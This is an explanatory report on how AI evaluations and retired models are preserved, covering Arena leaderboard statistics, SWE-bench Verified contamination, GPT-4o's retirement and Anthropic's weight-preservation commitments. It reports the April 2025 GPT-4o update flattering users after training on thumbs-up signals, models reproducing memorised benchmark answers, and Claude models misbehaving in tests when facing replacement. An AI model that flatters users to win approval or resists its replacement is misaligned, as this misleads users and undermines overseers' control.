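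OpenAI recommends moving evaluations to Promptfoo and explains how to recreate them there. Promptfoo is an open-source tool that keeps the prompts, test data and scoring rules in a file on the developer's own computer. This is better for preserving a baseline because the file survives if a dashboard closes. On OpenAI's forum, cboisen reported in *Deprecation notice* being unable to find the export button that the guide described. Teams that wanted to run the same test on both systems and compare the scores probably had to do so before the platform became read-only on 31 October.

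## Chatbot Arena and Papers with Code: leaderboards after models and sites are withdrawn

Unlike a team that keeps an evaluation in its own files, people who use a public leaderboard to compare models from many developers depend on the organisation that runs it. That organisation decides which models stay in the comparison and whether the site stays online. By spring 2025, Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard for language models, had almost stopped collecting votes on most of the models it ranked. Papers with Code, which tracked thousands of benchmarks, closed in July 2025.

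### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

University researchers launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. In 2026 Arena reported that users had cast more than 82 million votes.

Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rate players in sports and games. Each model i has a rating R, and the ratings of two models give the chance that voters prefer one to the other:

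P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model with a 70-point lead should win 60% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss. Arena chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes together, so it can use shared opponents to compare two models that never faced each other, much as Epoch AI links models through shared tests. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that with 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a rating by about six points.

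The method works only if, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If the two groups have never met in a battle, the votes can't show which is stronger. If one group has won every battle between them, the calculation can't produce a finite estimate of the gap, because a larger gap would always fit the votes better.

Either the mix of prompts must also stay stable, or every model must stay in the voting while the mix changes. Chatbot Arena met neither condition. Singh and colleagues found that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Mathematics and coding prompts also became more common.

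### Two models that never met

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and Arena then withdraws A. Two years later a new model, C, also beats B in 60% of votes. The formula puts both A and C 70 points above B, so it predicts that each would win half of the battles between them.

This estimate would be sensible if visitors had sent the same kinds of prompts throughout. But if A and B mostly answered short questions in English, while B and C mostly wrote code, the comparison between A and C depends on how A would have done against B on the newer prompts, which nobody knows.

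| A's share of votes against B on the newer prompts, if A had stayed | A's rating compared with C's | A's expected share of votes against C |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 120 points higher | 67% |
| 60% | Equal | 50% |
| 45% | 105 points lower | 35% |

The recorded votes fit all three rows equally well. More votes between B and C would make C's rating more precise but would not help us choose among the rows.

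If A has open weights, Arena can put it back into the voting and find out. If A is a closed model that its developer has retired, the old votes can still help a little, because an analyst could compare A with B, and B with C, on coding prompts only. Arena has released about two million votes from its first 16 months. About 90% of them lack the prompt and the answers, but they are labeled by language and type of task. An analyst couldn't tell from the labels whether the coding prompts had become harder.

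### Models that stopped receiving votes

Singh and colleagues used saved copies of the leaderboard to follow 243 public models from January 2024 to April 2025. They compared each model's battle count at different dates and found that 205 models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena's published code listed only 47 models as deprecated. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena.

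The paper describes all 205 models as "silently deprecated", but that count seems too high. The 205 and the 47 listed models add up to more than 243, so the two groups must overlap, and the paper's percentages for each type of model fit a total of 205 that includes the listed ones. Probably about 160 models left the voting without notice, which is still about two-thirds of the leaderboard.

Arena had retired or stopped sampling 80% of closed models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models. These groups differed much more in how often Arena gave notice. Its list of retired models included 30% of all closed models but almost none of the inactive open ones, so about half of all closed models were inactive and unlisted.

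Anyone can still run open models, so in most of these cases no developer had forced Arena to end the comparison. Visitors cast a limited number of votes, and Arena had reason to give more of them to new and highly ranked models, as it did. A new model needs votes before it can have a rating, and few people want to judge answers from a weak model that is two years old. Still, a small, steady share of the votes for some older models would have kept the comparison current.

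Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles between four imaginary models on two types of task to show how withdrawals can distort a ranking. The first half came mostly from one type and the second half mostly from the other. One model was weak on the first type and strong on the second, so one rival beat it 90% of the time at first and 20% later. When the team withdrew this model halfway through, the formula produced a completely different order than when all four stayed. The withdrawn model ranked too low, as expected, but so did one of the remaining models.

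A second simulation, using seven models of known strength, tested whether the formula needs the models to be connected through comparisons. The formula recovered the right order when any two models could be paired, but it put four of the seven in the wrong places when the team restricted the pairings until the network split into disconnected groups.

These results don't show how wrong Arena's actual ranking was. The team chose win rates that changed drastically between the two types of task, and it did not show that Arena's network had ever split. A split seems unlikely as long as each new model is compared with many established ones before they are withdrawn. The change in prompts is the more realistic problem because it did happen, and most of the older models were no longer available to answer the new prompts.

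Much of the paper is about another practice, private testing, in which developers could enter several unreleased variants of a model and publish a score only for the one they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. Because scores are noisy, the highest of several will usually be too high. When the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, one scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

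### Arena's reply and its later rules

In its reply to the paper, Arena wrote that every developer could test variants under a policy it had published in March 2024. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 identical variants would add around 11 points after 3,000 votes, and noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. The paper's formula gives about 18 points, so the two estimates are fairly close. The two sides differ more on variants of unequal quality, where Arena considers it a benefit that developers can find their best model.

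Arena also argued that any bias from selection disappears as new votes arrive. This is right for a model that stays in the voting, but a model removed from it soon after release keeps much of any advantage it had.

None of the factual errors that Arena alleged concerned the withdrawn models, and Arena promised to mark retired models explicitly. By September 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, had promised in its policy to publicly list every model retired from battles. The policy gave three example reasons for retiring a model: the public can no longer use it, a newer model in the same series exists, or several developers offer models that are both cheaper and strictly better. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, available models typically had an equal chance of being selected, with some adjustments. A developer also had to keep a newly launched model's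 API accessible for at least 30 days, or Arena would remove the model from the leaderboard. That may be long enough to collect the votes for a first rating, but it won't keep the model in the comparison when the prompts change a year later.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena also changed its calculations in July 2025 to give less weight to battles between frequently sampled models, partly because retired models can't collect more votes. Votes from battles against models no longer on the leaderboard still count, so a retired model's past battles can still help compare the models it was matched with.

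Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, claims that this reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however Arena selects models for battles. That claim is too strong if the prompts change, because reweighting can correct for how often two models were paired but can't supply votes on prompts that a retired model never received.

The prompts changed again in 2026. In March, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into battles, and in May it started counting those votes. These battles have longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Arena found that voters in them favoured the model on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the same developer had made the model used earlier in the chat. It added a correction for each bias. It also began adding the votes cast since March, but models retired by February received none of these votes.

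Arena now shows the best and worst rank that each model could have, given the margins of error. This discourages people from giving much weight to a difference of one or two places. The range accounts for chance in the voting but not for changes in the prompts over time, so an old model with many votes can look more precisely ranked than it is.

Stored records have been more useful where Arena changed only the scoring. In autumn 2026 it redefined two scores on its leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The old steerability score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena promised to publish earlier scores recalculated under the new definitions, which it can presumably do from saved sessions, even for models that have since been retired. The other redefined score, for command-line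 errors, uses a language model as the judge, which again raises the problem of keeping a grader available.

Other leaderboards also drop models that still work, but some announce it clearly. Android Developers' *Changelog* for Google's Android programming benchmark says Google archived Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Both models were still in service at the time. Google moved the benchmark to new testing software the same day. A reader who compares an archived score with a later one at least knows to check which software produced each.

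### What survived of Papers with Code

Papers with Code recorded which model had the best published result on each benchmark and linked research papers to their code. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor founded it, and Meta, then called Facebook, bought it in December 2019 and publicly promised to keep it neutral, open and free. Meta closed it without notice on 24–25 July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026). Visitors saw error messages, and within days the address redirected to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

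Papers with Code had 9,327 leaderboards, 79,817 links between papers and code, and 5,628 datasets. Much of this information survives in the last public snapshot, which is still on the project's GitHub account and includes files covering papers, methods, evaluation results and datasets, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026). Volunteers put another archive on Hugging Face. Codesota has an interest in how people see the closure because it offers its own leaderboards as a replacement, but it directs readers to the GitHub files for historical work.

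The snapshot still shows which results papers had reported on a benchmark by July 2025. Nobody updates it, so the best result in one of its tables may be long out of date. It also contains reported scores without the model outputs they were calculated from, so a researcher can see which papers used a faulty test but can't correct their scores.

Some contributors didn't know what had happened to their work. Arnaud asked on Hugging Face's forum, in *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, whether missing datasets would return or needed to be uploaded again. The person who replied called the situation complicated and couldn't explain it. Arnaud found only one discussion elsewhere, in which users had started making backups because nobody had any information.

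In 2026 Niels, who works on open-source projects at Hugging Face, introduced a successor to Papers with Code on the discussion site Hacker News. A successor can import the old tables, but to continue them its maintainers must find the results published since July 2025 and check that each new score uses the same version of the test.

### SWE-bench Verified: a withdrawn benchmark with working models

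Sometimes evaluators stop using a test while the models are still available. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each comes from a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

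OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, which wasn't mentioned in the problem description, so a correct fix with a different name would fail. Other tests checked for repairs that weren't in the description.

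Some of the answers were also in models' training data. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for certain problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number.

The audit's percentages imply that about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. A model that solved every other problem and none of those would score 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so there was little room left to improve without having seen the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved all 31 from memory, they added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points over the previous six months, so training on the answers could plausibly account for a gain of that size.

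OpenAI competes with the other developers on this benchmark, but readers don't have to take its main findings entirely on trust. OpenAI published examples that others can check, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark as flawed.

The old scores are still useful for large differences. OpenAI maintains that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress early on. Faulty tests can't explain why one model solved a fifth of the problems and a later one solved two-thirds. Exposure to the answers might explain part of such a gap, so the scores rank models roughly but don't give an exact rate of progress. They are little help in comparing two leading models a few points apart. Readers also need to know how each score was produced. Epoch AI, for example, runs only 484 of the 500 problems, and its scores from before and after February 2026 aren't directly comparable because it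 made major changes to its scaffold that month.

Evaluators who kept pass-or-fail results for each problem can drop the faulty problems, as METR could with its removed tasks. But OpenAI's announcement identifies only a few of the faulty problems, so outsiders would have to repeat much of the audit. The audit also covered only problems that were difficult for o3, and the other 362 may contain tests that accept bad fixes.

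OpenAI recommends replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, where it says it found less contamination, but still some. If a closed model was retired before SWE-bench Pro appeared, its SWE-bench Verified score may be the best available evidence of its coding ability. Evaluators can still link the two benchmarks by running current models on both, even though developers no longer need SWE-bench Verified scores for product launches.

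### A common format for results

Correcting an old score requires details that leaderboards often leave out. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project of the EvalEval coalition of evaluation researchers, proposes a standard format for recording these details and a shared repository for the records. The repository accepts results from public leaderboards, research papers and the logs of testing software, so it can cover models that nobody can run any more. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the format, and about 110 others commented more informally.

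| What a record contains | What a later reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Who ran the evaluation | Separate a developer's own claims from outside tests |
| Which model they tested | Avoid mixing different snapshots, if the record names the exact one |
| The generation settings | Notice when two scores come from different conditions |
| How they calculated the score | Recognise a change of grader or formula |
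| The output for each test item, if available | Remove faulty items or score the answers again |

The last row, for outputs, matters most for a retired model, and it is the one that contributors may leave empty. Requiring outputs would solve this for new results, but it would exclude most older ones, whose outputs no longer exist or were never public. It is probably better to accept incomplete records, provided readers can easily tell which ones include outputs.

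A complete log usually contains the test problems and solutions, so publishing every output also risks putting them into training data. OpenAI recommends protecting them with passwords for this reason. An archive could release the scores immediately and restrict the full logs to people who need to check them, but someone would have to decide who qualifies.

A common format makes results easier to copy, although it doesn't make different tests comparable. Researchers can keep the same records in several places, so they don't have to search for a backup if one site closes.

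## GPT-4o: one rollback, two retirements and a campaign for its weights

In April 2025, OpenAI found that a new version of GPT-4o was flattering users. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI needed an earlier version that it could put straight back into service, and copies of old scores and outputs would not have helped.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

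OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT sends to the model with each conversation. This change reduced the problem but didn't remove it. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

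OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, gave more detail. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by rewarding answers that score well on a mixture of signals, such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as a model exploiting quirks in the people who judge it to make its answers look better than they are.

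Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

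The previous version was a safety measure because it was ready to use and OpenAI already knew how it behaved with the public. Without it, OpenAI could have left the sycophantic version running with a patched prompt, moved everyone to a different model, or rushed out a newly trained fix. To restore the previous version, OpenAI needed the software to run it and enough computers to serve all its users, as well as the stored weights.

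A company needs its last good version for only a few weeks to roll back a faulty update, so the rollback is a weak argument for keeping a model for ten years. The faulty version is useful for longer because researchers could use it to check new tests for sycophancy. A good test should flag the April update and pass the version before it. OpenAI may run such checks internally, but outsiders can't. By May 2025 the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, while the API had only three dated text snapshots, the latest from November 2024.

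### Removed, restored and removed again

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT for most users the same day. Users protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and paying customers got the model back within days. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours. Altman said the company would watch GPT-4o usage before deciding how long to keep it. He later promised "plenty of notice" of any retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

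After GPT-4o returned to ChatGPT, users who selected it sometimes got answers from another model. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen. A researcher who studied emotional conversations with GPT-4o in ChatGPT that autumn may therefore have collected answers from two models.

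On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users only 15 days' notice, compared with the 90 days OpenAI gave users of o3 that May. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular purpose. In June, OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* described GPT-4o as retired but still listed it among the older models that administrators could switch on, probably because the list was out of date.

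Developers kept access to GPT-4o longer than ChatGPT users did. OpenAI closed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API alias for the version ChatGPT was using, four days after the ChatGPT retirement. The dated snapshots stayed in service, so the headline of VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* is too broad.

| Version | Notice given | End of access | Length of notice |
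|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025, restored for paying users within days | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| API snapshot of May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| API snapshots of August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

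The May 2024 snapshot presumably closed on schedule, since by mid-November OpenAI no longer listed it among coming shutdowns. The other two still work. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a checklist published on 4 December, still lists their shutdown for January. A complaint posted on OpenAI's developer forum in late October describes the January shutdown in its title as coming "without required notice".

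### OpenAI's reasons

In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) gave three reasons for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT: only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, retiring old models let the company concentrate on the ones most people used, and newer models could now offer what GPT-4o's users had liked. It said that feedback from users who valued GPT-4o's warmth and help with creative ideas had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded.

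The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o, because free users couldn't choose it. If one user in 20 had a paid plan, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. A petition from February 2026 objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand. If the 0.1% share applied to the weekly users of spring 2025, it would be about 500,000 people.

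Even so, OpenAI is probably right that most people had moved on. Two percent of paying users would still be a small share, and the company has to maintain, test and pay to run every model it offers. Low use is a reasonable ground for removing a model from a consumer product, but it is a poor measure of the model's value to research, since a single team can need a model that almost nobody else uses.

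The argument about adjustable personality depends on successors remaining available. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after it removed GPT-4o. In the API, OpenAI had recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as the replacement for chatgpt-4o-latest, but it shut down the replacement too on 23 July, so developers who had followed the advice had to find another one about five months later. The style settings carried over to later models, but nobody outside OpenAI can be sure that "Friendly" produces the same behaviour in each one.

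### Were the replacements equivalent?

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the most carefully coded study of the protest. It covers 1,482 English-language posts with the #Keep4o hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers independently read every post, settled on ten codes, then applied them to the whole collection with high agreement.

About 13% of the posts described practical dependence on GPT-4o. One person who used it as a creative partner called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion. Some users had named it and thought of it as an individual that could not move to another model, including one who wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

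Lai also examined why private disappointment became a public campaign. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The two groups did not clearly differ in their use of the language of grief or friendship. Lai concludes that the forced switch helped turn individual complaints into a shared protest. The evidence fits that explanation, but complaints about choice and claims about rights are close in meaning, so some overlap is unsurprising. The strongest result, a 51.6% rate among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, comes from only 31 posts.

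*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is a much larger study that deals with equivalence more directly. It covers 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted each post by theme, by up to two reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and by what the writer wanted done.

| Reason, among the 22,879 posts that gave one | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
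| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Wu's coding is less certain than Lai's because people have checked so little of it. One human researcher's coding of 200 sampled posts was compared with the majority result from five language models. Agreement was good on which posts complained of having no equivalent (0.80, where 1 is perfect) and ranged from 0.52 to 0.73 for the other main reasons. Wu had not yet checked the themes or demands this way. The sorting will also be hard to repeat once OpenAI retires GPT-4o mini in January.

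Both studies looked only at posts with the campaign's hashtag, so they can't show what most users thought. The posts came from fairly few accounts, 381 in Lai's study and 6,270 in Wu's, and the most active people are counted many times. The studies do establish that the complaint went beyond emotional attachment. Many people had built working habits around GPT-4o and believed its successors didn't support them.

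*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, noted that no published study had measured the users' claims. It also raised the possibility that the backlash came from grief at losing the model rather than from a considered judgement that its successor was less capable. Both could have motivated the same person. The best way to separate them would be a blind test in which regular users continue their own projects with the old and new models without knowing which is which.

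Researchers could still run such a test with the November 2024 snapshot until mid-January, but that snapshot might be the wrong version of GPT-4o. Users in a forum thread, *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, complained that the dated snapshots didn't behave like chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to bring the improvements in that version to a dated model, but Wu reports that it had not done so as of August 2026. If a blind test with the older snapshot found no difference, supporters could reasonably object that it hadn't tested the model they wanted to keep.

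### The safety case for withdrawal

The strongest argument for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT came from critics who said the model was unsafe for the people most attached to it. OpenAI did not give this reason in January. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts on X as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in a post he later deleted. VentureBeat reported the fuller argument that training from human feedback had made the model prone to flattering users, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing delusions. Such behaviour can make users feel understood while making a bad situation worse.

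The campaign to save GPT-4o is not enough to support the view that people fought its retirement because the model had become so good at pleasing them. Developers also protested when OpenAI withdrew Codex, and nobody thought that Codex had manipulated them. People will defend a product whether it harms or helps them, so a protest can't show which it does. The April update is better evidence of the problem, since OpenAI found that its training had pushed the model towards telling people what they wanted to hear. But that update lasted only a few days, and OpenAI retired the version without it.

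Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and in November seven more lawsuits accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). These are allegations, and a handful of cases can't show how often such conversations happened among hundreds of millions of users. The alleged harm develops over weeks of conversation, so a company would struggle to detect it with short tests.

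OpenAI acted on some of these concerns without removing the model. It moved sensitive conversations to other models and said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. Leaving GPT-4o in the API for another 11 months is less consistent with a serious safety concern, since any developer could build a companion app on it. It is plausible that OpenAI thought vulnerable people were more likely to use ChatGPT than the API, but safety may also not have been the main reason for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

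### Access for researchers and investigators

The safety case is about members of the public forming long relationships with GPT-4o. It hardly applies to researchers who send the model prepared prompts, and arguably gives them more reason to run the model. If GPT-4o did reinforce delusions, people designing safer chatbots need to know which prompts triggered this, how many turns it took, and whether the style settings in newer models have removed the behaviour or only made it less obvious. Giving researchers access on request would allow this work without returning the model to everyone.

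An investigator examining a particular conversation may need to rerun it on the same version of the model. The chat log shows what the model wrote, which is enough for many purposes. But only reruns on that version can show whether a harmful answer was rare or typical, and whether a warning or a different system prompt would have prevented it.

Suppose a user had a damaging conversation in ChatGPT in May 2025. The public API snapshots date from 2024, so none of them matches the model the user talked to. To rerun the conversation accurately, an investigator would need the May 2025 weights, the system prompt from that day and whatever ChatGPT's memory feature had added about the user. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, so leaving it out could change the result. For conversations after September 2025, the investigator would also need a record of which model wrote each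 answer.

A company facing a lawsuit must generally keep relevant evidence. A court would have to decide whether that includes a model's weights and surrounding software as well as the chat logs. OpenAI could preserve the weights and software without letting anyone else use GPT-4o, and a court could restrict access to supervised experts. The litigation is therefore a good reason to keep the model intact, but not to release it publicly.

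### The proposal to publish the weights

The campaign's demands changed as GPT-4o became harder to access. Its main petition, which began in April 2025, asked OpenAI to keep the model available in ChatGPT and the API, and had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. The February 2026 petition, which had 472 signatures, asked instead for the weights and architecture under a licence for non-commercial research. Most supporters evidently cared more about getting the chatbot back than about archiving it. Among the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, only 3.5% called for long-term preservation or independent use, though the collection ended less than seven weeks after the February retirement.

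In July 2026 a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, which also permits commercial use. The coalition argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's risks in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous action as low in its August 2024 safety report. Those ratings support the coalition's case on the three risks, but they applied to a version seven months older than the one it wanted. OpenAI also rated a fourth risk, persuasion, as borderline medium, and persuasion is much closer to what the lawsuits allege.

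On 7 October a long-standing supporter, BlueBeba, proposed an "archival open-weight" release on X. QbitAI describes the proposal as a general archive policy for retired models, with GPT-4o as the first case. OpenAI would publish the trained model under a suitable licence but keep its training data, training process, internal tools and later training methods private. BlueBeba compared this to leaving a finished dish without the recipe. OpenAI would also no longer have to run the model.

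For research, this would preserve GPT-4o better than any other option, but the choice of version would matter a lot. The March 2025 version is probably close to the one ChatGPT users remember, and it may be the version OpenAI restored after the April rollback. Many of the GPT-4o papers that Wolfrath and colleagues counted presumably relied on the dated API snapshots. An archive for both ChatGPT users and researchers would need several sets of weights.

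#### The Grok precedent

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already published older models. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 under Apache 2.0, and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Grok 4 was its leading model. This suggests that a developer can give away an old model and still sell a new one.

xAI released Grok-1 as a base model, without the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot, so people who downloaded it did not get the assistant that xAI's customers had used. Publishing GPT-4o in that form would do little for its supporters, because the personality they want to keep came largely from later training. The Grok 2.5 release included that training, but xAI's licence forbids using the model to train other general-purpose models. OpenAI could adopt a similar condition, but it would have trouble enforcing it once thousands of people had the files.

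Neither release provides much evidence about the particular risk of GPT-4o. The Grok models had no large group of users campaigning to keep them as companions, so xAI had less reason to worry about who would run them.

#### What OpenAI could not take back

OpenAI rolled back the April 2025 update in about a day because everyone was using the model through its servers. If it had published the weights, it could not do the same for copies people had downloaded. If researchers later found that GPT-4o responded badly to people in a certain kind of crisis, OpenAI could issue a warning or a corrected version, but the existing copies would not change.

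The risks of releasing GPT-4o's weights are less uncertain than they would be for a new model, because people have used it since May 2024 and its main faults are fairly well known. Open models that match or exceed it on many tasks are already available, so its weights would probably add little to what a hacker or a would-be bomb maker can do. The kind of harm alleged in the lawsuits is more likely. GPT-4o is distinctive for its manner, and a company could put the model into a companion app and advertise it as the one OpenAI took away.

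Releasing GPT-4o's weights would leave some of its protections behind. ChatGPT's age prediction and its switching of sensitive conversations are part of the service and wouldn't come with the weights. The model's trained refusals would, but a person with modest skills can usually weaken them with a little further training. OpenAI assessed this risk before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025 by deliberately retraining one of them to be more dangerous in biology and cybersecurity and measuring the result. A comparable test for GPT-4o would have to measure emotional manipulation over long conversations, which is harder to score than an answer about chemistry.

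#### Trade secrets

BlueBeba accused OpenAI of treating GPT-4o as obsolete enough to retire and yet valuable enough to lock away forever. Those positions are compatible, because a model can have too few users to justify running it and still contain information that a competitor would want. GPT-4o's weights would reveal its size and design, neither of which OpenAI has published.

The secrets may also concern products that are still on sale. OpenAI told customers in early 2026 that ChatGPT's voice and image features used separate models from the retired text model, but with a similar base. Its GPT-4o speech-to-text models will stay in the API until 26 February 2027. Competitors could therefore learn something about these related models if OpenAI published the text model. This objection should weaken as OpenAI replaces those products, so it is a better reason to delay publication for a few years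 than to refuse it permanently.

Many supporters would also get less from a release than they expect. GPT-4o's size is unknown, but the model is unlikely to run on an ordinary laptop. Most people would have to use it through another company, which could raise its prices or close. They would lose the memory and other features that OpenAI had built around the model in ChatGPT.

The case for publishing GPT-4o's weights now looks weaker than the case for keeping them and letting researchers apply to use them. On-request access would serve most of the research, except work by people OpenAI turned down, and would leave a later release possible. The July coalition had a similar fallback demand. If OpenAI had not yet decided whether to publish the weights, the coalition wanted it to promise publicly not to delete them. QbitAI reported in October that OpenAI had not responded.

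## Anthropic's commitment to keep model weights, and the cost of keeping models running

By October 2026, OpenAI had not answered the request to promise that it would never delete GPT-4o. Anthropic had made a similar promise about its own models in November 2025. It committed to storing them but not to letting outsiders use them again, citing the cost of running them. The strength of that reason depends on how often an old model has to be ready for use.

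### What Anthropic promised in November 2025

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all models it has publicly released and all models it deploys "for significant internal use moving forward". It promised to keep them for at least as long as the company exists.

When Anthropic deprecates a model, it will also write a post-deployment report and store it with the weights. For this report, Anthropic interviews the model in one or more sessions about its development, use and deployment, and records all the answers. Anthropic takes particular care to ask the model for any preferences about how the company should develop and deploy future models.

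Anthropic tried the procedure on Claude Sonnet 3.6 (the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) shortly before retiring it. The model's answers were generally neutral about its retirement, and included requests that Anthropic standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a trial support page. That page is probably *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, which suggests that users have Claude review conversations they enjoyed and write itself instructions based on them. This may well help someone who finds a new model too talkative, but it doesn't help a researcher, because a new model that imitates an old one's tone is still a different model.

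Anthropic gave four reasons for the commitments. Some users value specific models, and retiring models stops researchers from comparing them with current ones. Some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects.

People who disagree about the last reason can still support the promise. Willison, the software developer who had criticised the Codex shutdown, called two of the four reasons "bizarre science fiction" but fully supported archiving weights. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quoted him in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* and disagreed with that description. He called the commitments excellent first steps that went beyond anything he had seen from other developers. He assumed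 that Anthropic was already keeping the weights, in which case the announcement changed little in practice but made it harder for the company to stop.

### What Anthropic did not promise

Keeping the weights lets Anthropic make a past model available again, but the company promised only to preserve that ability. It said it was exploring whether to keep selected models publicly available after retirement as the cost of doing so fell. In early December 2026, Anthropic still wrote in its documentation that it hoped to bring past models back, but it gave no date.

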